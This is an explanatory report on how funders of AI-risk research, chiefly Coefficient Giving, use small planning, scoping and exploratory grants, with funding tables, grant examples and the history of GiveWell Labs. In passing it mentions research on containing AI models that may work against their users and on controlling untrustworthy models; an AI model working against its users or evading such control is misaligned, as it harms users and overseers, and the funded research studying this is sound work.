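# Planning and scoping grants in AI risk: how funders use small grants to choose research directions

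## Who funds work on AI risk, and how a grant is decided

A planning or scoping grant is a small sum that a funder gives mainly to find out whether a larger commitment makes sense. The few foundations that pay for research on catastrophic risks from artificial intelligence (AI) use these grants to help decide which lines of research to fund heavily. How useful a small grant is to them depends on how much money they have to give and how much work it takes them to decide on an ordinary grant.

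Coefficient Giving is the largest of these funders. In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, its chief executive, Alexander Berger, and its president, Emily Oehlsen, describe three kinds of worst case. The first is misuse. Someone might use AI to design a pathogen deadlier than any in nature, or a government might use it to lock in authoritarian rule. The second is that people will hand decisions to AI agents faster than anyone can safely manage, and lose control of them. The third is that military and information systems could change so fast that states escalate a crisis by accident. Berger and Oehlsen think good outcomes from AI are the most likely, but the grants are meant to address the bad ones. They pay for work such as testing for dangerous capabilities, developing methods to control untrustworthy models, policy research and training new researchers.

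AI companies do some of this work, but their incentives to do enough of it are weak. Coefficient Giving (2025) argues that the rewards for a more capable system come quickly and go to the company that built it, while the risks are uncertain and distant and fall mostly on other people. Governments could fill the gap, and several have set up AI safety institutes. Berger says in an interview with Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that these institutes have had trouble keeping staff. Berger also says that outside groups such as Redwood Research, which studies how to contain AI models that may be working against their users, "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support".

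Berger runs the organisation that funds Redwood, so the answer is not neutral, but the public figures are consistent with it. In late 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint fund with philanthropic partners for outside safety research. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* puts the fund at a little over $10 million. The British government's AI Security Institute has a fund of just over £27 million for alignment research, whose backers include companies and private donors. Neither figure includes what companies and governments spend on their own staff. Private funding is also small compared with that for other large risks. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) puts philanthropic spending on climate change at $9–15 billion in 2023, about twenty times its estimate for AI safety and security in 2024.

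### The funders

Coefficient Giving began as a partnership between GiveWell, which looks for cost-effective charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It became an independent organisation in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). It was called Open Philanthropy until 18 November 2025, and its older grants and essays carry that name. Along with the new name, it turned its programme areas into funds that outsiders can pay into, as part of a plan to raise money from more donors. Tuna and Moskovitz still supply most of the money.

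Manifund, a website where donors give to publicly posted projects, publishes the fullest list of the other funders. The figures below are from its *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), as updated on 1 November 2026, and cover AI safety only. Many are best guesses from public information.

| Funder | Where the money comes from, or what it does | 2025 ($ million) | Expected 2026 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
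| Coefficient Giving | Mainly Tuna and Moskovitz | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | Advises major donors and runs its own funds | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | Swiss nonprofit, formerly Polaris Ventures | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | Pools money from more than a dozen donors | no figure | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | Jaan Tallinn, joined in 2026 by Moskovitz | 35 | 64 |
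| Lightcone Commons | Shared funding rounds, launched in July 2026 | 0 | 45 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Several donors; fills urgent gaps | about 15 | 40 |
| Schmidt Sciences | Eric and Wendy Schmidt; academic research | 10 | 20 |
| BlueDot Impact | Training organisation that makes fast, small grants | 0 | 11 |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | Jan Beckers, a German investor | no figure | about 10 |
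| Manifund | Donors on its own website | 6 | 8 |
| Transformative AI Fund | Successor to the Long-Term Future Fund | 1.2 | 4 |

Coefficient Giving accounts for about 72% of the 2025 column and about 54% of the 2026 column. The field depends on one source more than this drop suggests, because some of the growth elsewhere comes from Coefficient Giving or its main funder, Dustin Moskovitz. Moskovitz is funding $29.0 million of the $63.1 million that SFF recommended in its main 2026 round, and BlueDot received a $25.6 million grant from Coefficient Giving in 2025. Some of the 2026 forecasts are also uncertain. Longview's $200 million comes from a hiring page that it has since taken down, and by November the OpenAI Foundation had not published a list of the AI grants it was finalising in June.

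Depending on so few donors creates problems of its own. Policy groups lose credibility if all their money comes from one place, and Coefficient Giving acknowledges that many grantees want Good Ventures to supply only a minority of their budget. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, also suspects that both Tallinn and Moskovitz have much of their wealth in AI. If so, a crash in the industry would reduce the funding in several rows of the table at once. New money could lessen the dependence on these donors, particularly money from Anthropic staff now that the company has gone public. But in July 2026, the first edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* found that nearly all the big funders, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, were long-standing ones.

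Coefficient Giving's own totals differ from Manifund's. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, written in September 2026 by the head of Coefficient Giving's grantmaking in those two areas, reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with over $1 billion expected in 2026. Commitments in August 2026 alone were $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

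The 2025 totals of $351 million and $409 million differ because they count different things. Coefficient Giving counted its commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (the training and support of people entering the field). Manifund added up two public lists of grants, with $324.3 million from the Navigating Transformative AI Fund and $85.0 million from a second fund for global catastrophic risks, a category wider than AI. Manifund's total therefore probably includes some grants that have little to do with AI. It also misses some AI grants, because the public lists are incomplete. They show 189 grants from the Navigating Transformative AI Fund in 2025, but Berger wrote in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that the technical safety team, only one of the teams working on transformative AI, made more than 200.

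The "$1 billion" figure for 2026 also covers different things in different sources. In September it meant AI work alone, with biosecurity counted separately. A recruiting notice from Coefficient Giving put the total for AI and biosecurity together at around $1 billion. A staff member's hiring appeal in May, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, put AI grants from Good Ventures alone at about the same amount. All three figures imply roughly a tripling in a year. In March, Berger had warned that AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026.

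### From first conversation to payment

Most of Coefficient Giving's grants start with its own staff looking for people to fund, rather than with open calls for applications. The grant investigator is the staff member who examines a possible grant and argues for or against it. The approvers are the investigator's manager and senior leaders. The recipient supplies the plan, the budget and much of the information. Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* divides the work into five stages.

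1. Strong interest. The investigator talks to a possible recipient, then writes a short note for a manager or other senior colleague on how promising the idea looks and which questions need answers. The point is to avoid asking anyone for detailed information unless the grant has a good chance.
2. Investigation. The investigator looks into the planned work, the case that it would matter and the obstacles the recipient expects. Recipients also have to explain what they would do with grants of different sizes.
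3. Conditional approval. The investigator submits a fuller case, and the approvers discuss it and decide, often within one or two weeks. Sometimes they send a proposal back for substantial changes, such as a narrower focus or money for an extra hire.
4. Formal approval. Coefficient Giving's main company generally does not pay grants itself. It recommends them to a sister organisation or an outside partner, such as the Good Ventures Foundation, which carries out legal checks and pays.
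5. Evaluation and close. The investigator may ask for news of the project, commonly every six months, and opens a new investigation if the grant is eligible for renewal.

The third decision, conditional approval, matters most. More than 99.5% of the grants that passed it were paid, and in most of the remaining cases the recipient had asked to cancel or postpone. In 2024 the median wait from approval to payment was 22 days for individuals and for American nonprofits other than universities, 50 days for American universities, and 76 days for universities elsewhere.

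An ordinary investigation takes one to three months and about 20 hours of the recipient's time. Complex or multi-year commitments usually take four to six months. Including approval and payment, an ordinary grant takes two to six months from the start of the investigation to the arrival of the money. Twenty hours is a lot of work for a $20,000 grant, though trivial for a $2 million one, and the investigator has to spend time on it too. A funder that wants to make many small grants therefore needs a less time-consuming way to decide them.

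Coefficient Giving lets some grants skip parts of its standard approval process. Certain senior programme staff can recommend "discretionary" grants from a small pool of money without a strong-interest note or a discussion among approvers. The paying body's legal checks presumably still apply, since the staff member is only making a recommendation. Applicants who have already sent a proposal through an open call may go straight to conditional approval, and a renewal can skip the strong-interest stage if it is not much larger than the previous grant. Some funds use that stage only for large or complex grants. According to Coefficient Giving, the process was sped up in 2026, and a typical grant now needs active sign-off from just one person besides the investigator.

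Funders also follow up less on small grants. By default, recipients don't have to write a report unless the law requires one, as it typically does for grants to individuals, and there may be no check-in on the smaller grants. This saves everyone time, but it is awkward if the funder made the grant to learn something.

Other funders have built quicker routes from the start. At SFF, about 40 people each have a budget of roughly $400,000–500,000 to approve grants between the main rounds. Manifund reports that BlueDot offers up to $20,000 through an application that takes about 15 minutes, and decides in five days on average.

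Speed matters because Coefficient Giving is now limited more by staff time than by money. By Manifund's count, 43 Coefficient Giving staff work on AI-focused grant teams. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* predicted that a new recruit would direct more than $30 million in the first year, and warned that with one recruit fewer the money would usually go unspent for another year. A commenter who had evaluated grants for SFF found this hard to believe. SFF's temporary evaluators look around for a month or two, then move millions of dollars to groups that seem good and short of funds. The commenter argued that Coefficient Giving could do the same if this approach works, and that SFF should stop if it doesn't.

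The author replied that some good groups want money from other donors, and others could not use more money well enough to meet the funder's standard. Most of the new staff time would go into active grantmaking anyway, where the funder identifies a gap and looks for someone to fill it. This takes far more hours per dollar than answering applications. The author also conceded that some groups were waiting only because nobody had time to investigate them. The commenter seems to have been right that a lighter process would have reached those groups sooner.

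### Choosing before the results are in

A more careful investigation can show whether a team is competent and its budget sensible, but is much less likely to show whether the research will reduce the risk. Berger and his colleagues can check whether a programme to reduce lead poisoning is working by measuring the lead in people's blood. For a goal such as making a global catastrophe less likely, Coefficient Giving finds formal cost-effectiveness estimates less useful for individual grants, and relies more on intermediate goals and on ranking opportunities against one another. Nothing forces a foundation to stop funding the wrong research direction, whereas a company that picks the wrong product eventually runs out of money.

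In the early years it was unclear even whether an intervention would help or do harm. In 2020 Luke Muehlhauser, who directs the AI governance programme, asked whether tighter regulation in the United States and Europe would reduce catastrophic risk, or increase it by favouring AI development in countries with lower safety standards. Berger and Oehlsen recall that this uncertainty led them to give recipients a lot of freedom and to fund people who disagreed about both the dangers and the remedies. The practice has continued. One group they had funded found that language models could help people with little laboratory training develop new pathogens, while another found that the models of the time did not substantially raise the risk of a biological attack.

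Funders who spread their money around still have to choose, and waiting for better evidence is also a choice. Coefficient Giving admits that it was slow to act on the view that more capable AI models were making technical safety research more worthwhile. Its spending on that research rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, an increase its staff described at the time as playing catch-up.

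Research directions are also hard to judge in hindsight. In May 2026 the researcher Dan Braun set out to honour people who had taken risks on ambitious research that failed or had yet to succeed. He gave up on listing their projects because he was uncomfortable choosing whom to include without a more thorough analysis (Braun 2026, *Dan Braun's Shortform*). Another researcher, replying under the name Buck, was glad that people had pursued the work of ARC, a theoretical research group, but thought mechanistic interpretability had probably been bad for the field because of what its researchers could have been doing instead. Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out how a model's internal parts compute its answers. Schmidt Sciences was seeking proposals on interpretability at the time, in a call that closed the day after Braun's post.

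## What counts as a planning, scoping or exploratory grant

A funder that can't tell which research direction will produce useful results can pay someone to find out more before it commits. A planning grant pays a recipient to work out a project, a team or a proposal before a larger funding decision. A scoping study is funded work that maps a problem and the options for working on it, so that someone can decide what to fund. The recipient of a planning grant usually hopes to carry out the plan, but the author of a scoping study may not want to carry out any of the options. Both belong to the wider class of exploratory grants, which are small, lightly vetted grants that a funder makes largely for what it or the recipient will learn.

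The main purpose of each of these grants is to improve a decision. They tend to be small because finding out whether to fund a project should cost much less than funding it. But size doesn't reliably identify them, since many small grants aren't meant to inform a decision and a few large ones pay almost entirely for planning.

A more useful check is to imagine that the recipient spends the money and then reports that the idea isn't worth pursuing. A planning grant would still have succeeded, and might have saved the funder a much larger sum, whereas a grant to hold a conference or open an office would have failed.

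### Trying the definitions on real grants

Most published grant descriptions are a sentence or two long, so small differences in wording matter. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, received $24,350 from Open Philanthropy as a "planning grant" to explore possible projects in AI governance. The word "possible" matters because nobody had settled on a project, and CNAS could have concluded that it had nothing worth proposing. The money would have covered a few months of one researcher's time at most.

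CNAS has also received ordinary project money from the same funder. In October 2020, it received $116,744 for work by Paul Scharre, a researcher there, according to Open Philanthropy's *Center for a New American Security — AI and Security Projects*. The subject is nearly as vague as in the planning grant, but this money was for doing the projects. A grant of $5,149,398 over three years followed in July 2022. The description in Good Ventures' *Center for a New American Security — Work on AI Governance* doesn't mention the planning grant, so the published record doesn't show whether the planning grant influenced this one.

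The clearest match to the definition is a $100,000 grant made in May 2025 to Atlas Computing, a nonprofit that studies whether formal specifications (mathematically precise statements of what a program must do) could help steer future AI models. The grant paid it to explore topics in technical AI safety and to develop what Good Ventures' *Atlas Computing — Research Exploration* calls "concrete project proposals for potential future funding", which a funder can turn down.

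Altruistic Technology Labs (altLabs), which works on technology to reduce biological risks, is harder to classify. In December 2020, Open Philanthropy gave it $250,000, about ten times what CNAS got, for "a strategic planning process". The grant was titled *Altruistic Technology Labs — Planning Grant*, but altLabs had already received $440,525 in May 2019 for its work on preventing biological catastrophes. A strategic plan should help an organisation decide what to do, so the grant passes the basic test of producing a better decision. But the description doesn't mention a larger grant that the plan was meant to inform. It may have been a planning grant in the full sense, or ordinary support for an existing grantee that needed a new strategy.

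A grant doesn't count as planning, scoping or exploratory just because it is small. Daniel Dewey, then a grant investigator at Open Philanthropy, handled a $6,771 grant to Stanford University for a workshop on machine learning and computer security at NeurIPS, a major AI conference. Attendees presumably learned something, but the grant description doesn't include any later decision that the workshop would improve.

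The other grant was $100,000 for research on machine learning security, led by Professor Dan Boneh and a PhD student, Florian Tramèr. This field studies how trained models behave in the worst case, such as when someone is trying to fool them. Open Philanthropy gave three reasons for the grant: Tramèr was a very strong student, excellent work in the field would be very important for AI safety, and more funding would move the field in a good direction. All three would hold even if Open Philanthropy learned nothing from the result. Atlas Computing also received $100,000, so only their purpose distinguishes the two grants.

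Every grant is exploratory to some degree. Open Philanthropy would have learned how Boneh's group used $100,000, and that might have helped it judge a later request. This is why the definition depends on a grant's *main* product, though that can still be difficult to determine. The descriptions are only a sentence or two long, so they leave out most of the grant investigator's thinking, and most carry a note that the investigator reviewed the text but did not write it. A grant that looks like plain research support may have started as a way to get to know a team.

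### Seed money, pilots, discretion and desk research

Seed funding pays to start an organisation. It is easy to confuse with planning money because founders usually need a few months to plan before they open. Open Philanthropy's *Tyler Whitmer Scoping Work for Biosecurity Legal Research* describes a $125,000 grant for scoping work on "a possible organization" that would do legal research to improve biosecurity. Whitmer could have found that no such organisation was needed. Despite the title, this is closer to a planning grant than to a scoping study, since Whitmer was planning one particular organisation.

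Open Philanthropy recommended $200,000 to support David Coman-Hidy and Andrea Gunn while they planned a group to support the farmed animal welfare movement, including its strategy, structure and first projects. The grant description doesn't use the term "planning grant", though it would fit. But they already intended to found the organisation, so most of the remaining questions were about how to do it. The funder would probably have been disappointed if they had concluded that the idea was a bad one. The grant is therefore on the border between a planning grant and seed funding.

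Coefficient Giving made this distinction explicitly in its 2026 *Request for Proposals* for "Launchpad Funds", which invited people to start or expand funds for problems in global health and wellbeing. Pre-seed grants run from $200,000 to $10 million over up to two years and are meant for learning about the idea and reducing the risk of scaling it up. Seed and scaling grants start at $10 million, last up to three years, and go mostly to work on the problem itself. Coefficient Giving expected to make at least ten pre-seed grants and at least three seed and scaling grants.

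The pre-seed rules closely match the standard description of a planning grant. Applicants say which uncertainties they would resolve through scoping. Coefficient Giving doesn't promise a follow-on grant, which is a later grant to the same recipient that builds on an earlier one. It expects many recipients to discover problems with their original plans, and some to be better off winding down. Someone with a good idea who doesn't want to run a fund can use the grant period to look for a manager.

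The range is so wide that the label is inaccurate near the top. A $200,000 grant supports one person developing a strategy. Larger grants also pay for a team, and the largest also pay for a first round of exploratory grants to others. A fund that has staff and is already making grants has gone beyond planning, even if Coefficient Giving still intends to learn from it before deciding on the next $50 million.

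Pilot funding pays for trying out a method at small scale. For example, Good Ventures' *Grants Database* lists an April 2020 grant of $1 million to Mercy Corps, an aid organisation, to run a seasonal migration pilot together with a randomised trial. The check of imagining a negative answer doesn't help much here, because a well-run trial that finds no benefit is valuable too. A pilot grant differs from a planning grant because it pays the recipient to try a method that is ready, while a planning grant comes earlier, when people are still deciding what the method, the team or the budget should be.

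What makes a grant discretionary is who may approve it. From May 2021 to January 2026, some senior staff at GiveWell could recommend a certain amount each year in small grants without spending much time on evaluating them. The list that GiveWell (2026) has published contains 19 such grants, from $50,000 to $855,000. Three have "scoping" or "planning" in their titles:

- $53,740 to Spark Microgrants, for scoping a maternal and newborn health programme;
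- $77,523 to One Acre Fund, for planning research on its tree programme;
- $451,212 to One Acre Fund, for scoping a way of chlorinating water in Rwanda.

Other grants on the list paid for travel awards at a tropical medicine society or gave unrestricted support to Our World in Data, a website that publishes statistics. A quick approval route suits exploratory grants, since a question that costs little to answer doesn't justify a long investigation, but it also suits many other grants. GiveWell closed the programme in February 2026, when it gave the leaders of its research subteams more authority to approve grants under $1 million, a change that did not make scoping work less useful to GiveWell.

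Speed and tolerance of failure don't by themselves make a grant exploratory either. EA Funds describes its new Transformative AI Fund as early-stage, fast and tolerant of failure, but the fund's stated aim is to build up enough organisations to use an expected wave of donations. A grant from this fund to a new training programme would succeed if the programme grew, whether or not anyone learned much from the grant.

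Finally, a funder's staff can explore a subject themselves. In 2015 Open Philanthropy carried out what Coefficient Giving's *Key Writings on AI Development From Our Staff* calls a "shallow investigation" of AI risk while deciding whether to make the subject a priority. This served the same purpose as a scoping study but had no outside recipient. Similarly, Coefficient Giving's *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* explains that in active grantmaking, staff scope the project or organisation first, then recruit a founder and reshape the plan around that person's strengths and views. The gaps it lists include tools to detect dangerous AI behaviour outside the laboratory and ways to verify that countries are keeping to an AI treaty.

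Scoping in-house costs no grant money, but it takes a lot of staff time, which Coefficient Giving is short of. A scoping grant pays outsiders to do some of that work, and it can be very cheap. In November 2024, Open Philanthropy gave Arb Research $5,000 to update a review of AI safety research agendas, according to Longterm Wiki's *Arb Research — Shallow Review of AI Safety Research*. This was in effect a scoping study, because knowing who is working on what helps funders choose what to fund, although neither the title nor the description uses the term.

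The trade-off is that an outsider may not know which facts would change the funder's mind. In active grantmaking, the founder joins after the funder has formed a view of what is needed, whereas a planning grant lets the recipient shape the project from the start. The better approach probably depends on whether the funder or the recipient understands the problem better. A programme officer who has spent years on AI policy may know exactly which organisation is missing, but is less likely to know how to build software that stops the theft of a model's weights (the learned numbers that make the model work).

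### Exploration in the application rules

Small exploratory grants used to depend mostly on a grant investigator deciding to propose one. More recently, Coefficient Giving gave them their own category in a public call for proposals, *Global Health and Wellbeing in an Era of Transformative AI*. The call invited applications for work on how very capable AI could change health and incomes, particularly in poorer countries. Mousa (2026), a programme officer at Coefficient Giving, announced it on 19 June. The closing date was 21 August, and the expected total was $10–30 million.

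The call did not cover catastrophic risks from AI, which fall under Coefficient Giving's Navigating Transformative AI Fund. It is evidence of how the largest funder of AI safety handles exploratory grants in a neighbouring field, and only indirectly of what the funder does on AI risk. It is still useful because it sets out three tiers, each with a different process.

| | Exploratory | Standard | Major |
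|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Under $100,000 | $100,000 to $1 million | $1 million to $10 million |
| Purpose | Research and writing, scoping studies, prototypes of future work, short policy work | New hires, larger research programmes, starting an organisation of one to three people | Larger new organisations, building up institutions, substantial policy work, complicated groundwork |
| Process after applying | A decision | Follow-up questions or a direct decision | The application is only an expression of interest; selected applicants then write a full proposal |
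| Review | Rolling | Rolling | Monthly |

An expression of interest is a very short first application that a funder uses to decide whom to ask for a full proposal. In the major tier, this means fewer applicants write a long document for nothing. In the exploratory tier, applicants submit only the short application, so the work of applying is roughly in proportion to the grant, unlike the 20 hours that an ordinary investigation takes.

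The drawback is that Coefficient Giving has to decide on very little information. David Reinstein commented on the announcement in July, referring to a limit of 2,000 characters, or about 300 words, and asking how much of the case for a standard grant had to fit into that space and whether applicants could link to a longer document or a budget. The question matters even more in the exploratory tier, where applicants may have no later chance to add anything.

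Coefficient Giving sorts the applications by size, which only partly matches the purposes it lists. Some of its examples for the exploratory tier are scoping studies in the strict sense. One is research on how funders should change their cost-effectiveness estimates and grantmaking if AI advances quickly. Another would identify the data that AI would make much more valuable, and rate each dataset by importance and production cost. A funder could use either study almost directly to choose its next grants. But the tier also includes a "prototype", which is closer to a pilot, and a short policy paper, which may not inform a funding decision.

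The most expensive tier also includes planning work. One example is a design study, which could cost more than $1 million, for an international partnership that would help poor people benefit from AI. A small team would work out the governance, law and politics before anyone launched the institution. The same tier includes an audit of digital payment and identity systems in poorer countries, paired with seed money to fill the worst gaps, so a single grant could pay for both finding the problem and starting to fix it.

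Scoping grants also differ from planning grants in whether they can be renewed. Money to found an organisation is typically renewable, while money for a discrete piece of work is not. Someone who writes a scoping study can't assume that a good report will lead to a second grant, and might see someone else funded to carry out its recommendations. This gives the writer less reason to exaggerate the promise of an idea, but it may also put off people who want to do the work themselves, who often know the most about it.

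The decision can also belong to someone other than Coefficient Giving. Under the call, research proposals need a clear path to impact, such as a good chance of informing a particular person or body with an important choice to make. A finance ministry deciding how to raise taxes after AI has reduced wages would qualify, as would another donor. The exploratory tier is therefore broader than a planning grant, which normally serves the funder and the grantee, and Coefficient Giving can count a study as useful even if it never funds the subject again.

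On AI risk itself, Coefficient Giving's *Navigating Transformative AI* page carries a call for founders called Project Tailwind, which also uses planning grants.

### The labelled grants

The public databases contain only a few AI-risk grants whose title or description refers to planning or exploration. The table below lists six, along with the two biosecurity grants already described.

| Recipient | Field | Date | Amount | What the money was for |
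|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percy Liang, Stanford University | AI | March 2017 | $25,000 | Time to take part in the review of a much larger grant |
| Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) | AI | September 2020 | $118,307 | Exploring projects on AI accidents and technology competition |
| Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), Stanford University | AI | September 2020 | $67,000 | The same subject |
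| Rice, Hadley, Gates and Manuel, a consulting firm | AI | September 2020 | $25,000 | The same subject, under a contract |
| CNAS | AI | no date | $24,350 | Exploring projects on AI governance |
| Atlas Computing | AI | May 2025 | $100,000 | Exploring safety topics and writing proposals |
| altLabs | Biosecurity | December 2020 | $250,000 | Strategic planning |
| Tyler Whitmer | Biosecurity | no date | $125,000 | Scoping a possible legal research organisation |

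The six AI grants add up to $359,657, about a thousandth of what Coefficient Giving committed to AI work in August 2026 alone. Even if the true total were 20 times as high, planning grants would be a very small part of its spending. Open Philanthropy made all six grants, and Luke Muehlhauser of the AI governance programme investigated at least four of them.

Three of the grants look like a single exercise. Good Ventures dates its grants to CSIS and CISAC to September 2020, and Longterm Wiki, which compiles grant records, gives the same month for the consulting contract. All three paid for exploring possible projects on the risk of AI accidents when countries or companies compete over technology. Muehlhauser had apparently chosen the subject but not the project or the organisation to run it, and for about $210,000 he could see what a think tank, a university centre and a consulting firm would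 each come up with.

That would fit the position Muehlhauser described the same year. Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* says the programme had no concrete list of intermediate goals because its views on what would help were still changing a lot. The programme did favour more work on ways to gain high assurance that advanced AI systems will behave as intended, which is close to the subject of the three grants. Several small exploratory grants make more sense than one large programme when a funder has a rough topic but no firm plan.

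The table is incomplete, partly because a search by title misses most of these grants. Of the six on AI, only Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University — Percy Liang Planning Grant* and the Atlas Computing grant have "planning" or "exploration" in their titles. The CNAS grant is listed under "AI Governance Projects", and the word "planning" appears only inside the entry. Muehlhauser's list of 37 grants made between 2015 and 2020 at least partly for AI governance gives recipients and years but doesn't mark any as planning grants. GiveWell's labels are easier to search, and so are some in Good Ventures' global health programme. The programme's published entries for January 2025 include a $54,620 "Scoping Grant for Vaccine Delivery" to Zipline, a drone delivery company.

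Contracts are a bigger gap, because Open Philanthropy normally doesn't publish contractor agreements. It made an exception for the one with Rice, Hadley, Gates and Manuel. Contracts suit scoping studies, since the funder wants a particular report by a particular date, so the studies most likely to have shaped Open Philanthropy's decisions may be the least likely to appear in a database. Search terms also miss work that has the right purpose but a different name, such as Arb Research's $5,000 review.

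## Giving in order to learn, and what the information is worth

The idea of making small grants to learn about a subject predates Coefficient Giving's work on AI and comes from GiveWell Labs, a project inside GiveWell. GiveWell Labs looked at giving that was riskier and more complicated than supporting the proven charities GiveWell usually recommended. It took the name Open Philanthropy Project in 2014. Good Ventures had the final say on its early grants and paid for most of them.

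In December 2011, Good Ventures gave GiveWell a $50,000 "learning grant", its term for a grant made to learn about a promising organisation or cause. *Good Ventures*, a Stanford Graduate School of Business teaching case, describes how Cari Tuna used such grants to shape the foundation's focus areas. Tuna also co-funded projects with other foundations, partly to see how funders with large staffs made and evaluated decisions.

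### Supporters and evaluators

The argument for giving to learn is that a funder can find out more from an organisation it has already helped. GiveWell's *More on the ranking of our top charities* (2012) defines a supporter as someone who has helped an organisation get money, and an evaluator as someone who might do so in the future. Its main example is VillageReach, a health charity that became more willing to spend time on GiveWell's questions after GiveWell had directed significant funds to it. GiveWell's staff also felt more comfortable asking questions. They made a field visit of several days, published detailed updates and substantially revised their views.

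That is only one case, though other large funders told GiveWell they had noticed the same thing. Evaluators also have an advantage, because applicants hoping for money have a strong reason to answer questions, and some of that reason disappears once the money arrives. GiveWell also had some trouble communicating with the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative, a deworming charity, while following up on its work that year. Being a supporter probably helps, but how much depends on the recipient.

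GiveWell thought deworming probably did significantly more good per dollar than giving cash to poor families. It still ranked GiveDirectly, which gives cash, above the deworming charity, partly for the chance to learn. Staff also had more confidence in GiveDirectly as an organisation and a clearer idea of what it would do with extra money.

Eric Friedman, a reader, objected that learning about charities should be most useful when they might turn out at least as good as the leading ones. He asked why GiveWell would study cash transfers so closely if they were likely to remain behind. GiveWell replied that it wanted general lessons about aid, such as how well poor people invest money when they decide for themselves.

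Friedman was right that, for any single decision, information isn't worth paying for if it can't change which option is best. GiveWell's reply is also reasonable, because a funder makes many decisions and one lesson can improve several. But this reply could justify almost any grant, since funders learn something from every grant they make.

A later post, GiveWell's *Near-term grantmaking*, is more specific about how a funder can learn from a grant. The grant might improve the funder's access to an organisation, pay directly for work that produces useful information, or serve as an experiment that tests the funder's beliefs. Planning grants and scoping studies mostly pay for information directly, though they often improve access too. GiveWell was wary of experiments because finding out what a project achieved is usually a major undertaking, and a funder that doesn't commit to it can easily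 learn nothing.

### The 2013 list

By October 2013, GiveWell Labs wanted to study several causes in depth. It couldn't spare any of its staff to work full-time on one cause, and it had no specialist it was ready to hire. Karnofsky (2013), in *Deep Investigations of New Causes*, listed what it could do in the meantime. Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell who later ran Open Philanthropy, suggested five approaches:

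- hire a possible future programme officer as a consultant, to look for grants or work out how to find them;
- hire a consulting group to develop a strategy for the cause;
- pay several people with relevant backgrounds to propose a strategy together;
- make exploratory grants of around $100,000 to small or new organisations, academics, or departments of larger organisations;
- have GiveWell's own staff investigate particular questions.

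Luke Muehlhauser's three exploratory grants on AI accidents, made seven years later, look a lot like items from this list.

Karnofsky proposed to vet the exploratory grants less thoroughly than GiveWell's usual recommendations, because GiveWell Labs was short of staff and had more money available than it could find ways to use. Fifty projects at $100,000 each would cost $5 million, which he put at a fraction of one per cent of what Good Ventures would eventually give. That estimate has held up, since Tuna and Moskovitz have now given away more than $5 billion through Good Ventures, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, a 2026 interview with Tuna. If the fifty projects had made that giving even a tenth of one per cent more effective, they would have paid for themselves.

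It is less clear how much a funder would learn from fifty grants that each got so little staff time. Karnofsky expected many of the projects to lead nowhere, and reserved the right to stop following up when a recipient was uncommunicative. That saves time, but it is hard to reconcile with GiveWell's warning about learning nothing. A funder that skips the investigation before a grant needs to spend some time on the grant afterwards. It will also learn most from people who are good at reporting progress, who may not be the best researchers. This was less of a problem for Karnofsky than it would be for a funder choosing between research directions, because he was partly looking for future programme officers, who need to communicate well.

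A grant can also be an expensive way to buy information. If a funder pays two salaries for a year and gets a few days of conversation in return, it might have done better to commission a survey or hire an expert for a week. The grant makes more sense if the work is useful in itself, or if only the recipient can find the answer.

### The shallow investigation of AI risk

GiveWell Labs studied causes at three depths. A shallow investigation gave staff a basic understanding of the problem, what could be done about it and who else was funding it. A medium-depth investigation added a fairly representative picture of who worked on the problem and what they disagreed about. A deep investigation would probably include grants made in order to learn at first, and better-grounded recommendations later. In the shallow and medium stages, GiveWell looked for the information most likely to change its views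 for each hour of research. In 2013 it was considering seven causes for a deep investigation, including geoengineering research, factory farming and criminal justice reform, but AI risk wasn't one of them.

Open Philanthropy published its shallow investigation of AI risk, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, in 2015. Staff already knew the arguments that the problem was important, so they began by asking why mainstream computer scientists had shown so little interest in them. They paused the investigation when they heard about a conference on this subject, and then attended it. This let them learn with little effort, because somebody else had already gathered the people they wanted to hear from.

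The investigation found that few people were working on the problem. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute, two of the main groups, each had about $1 million a year. Staff had also looked for sophisticated arguments that the risks weren't worth preparing for, and found those they saw largely unconvincing.

Open Philanthropy's staff were much less sure that research would help, and acknowledged that it was hard to know in advance whether it would reduce the risk. They argued that the field was small, that many machine learning researchers had called for more work, and that success seemed plausible to them and their two main advisers. One was Dario Amodei, then a researcher at Baidu and now chief executive of Anthropic. These were reasons to look further, but they weren't evidence that any particular line of research would succeed. Staff also thought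 the largest risks were probably decades away, so other people might do the most important work later and make the early efforts redundant.

The write-up ended with questions for further investigation, including which kinds of technical research mattered most, who should do it, and whether a philanthropist could build up the field by funding PhD students and fellowships. More reading could only partly answer these questions, because the answers depended in part on what researchers would do if funded.

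Open Philanthropy took the next step in 2016, committing staff time before it spent much money. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an essay with the same main title as the investigation, Karnofsky announced that AI risk would be a major priority that year. Karnofsky's biggest reservation had been tractability, meaning whether extra work on a problem can make progress, because AI might change so much that present-day technical work would be irrelevant by the time it mattered. The belief that transformative AI had at least a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years weakened that view, as did conversations about technical problems that researchers could already work on.

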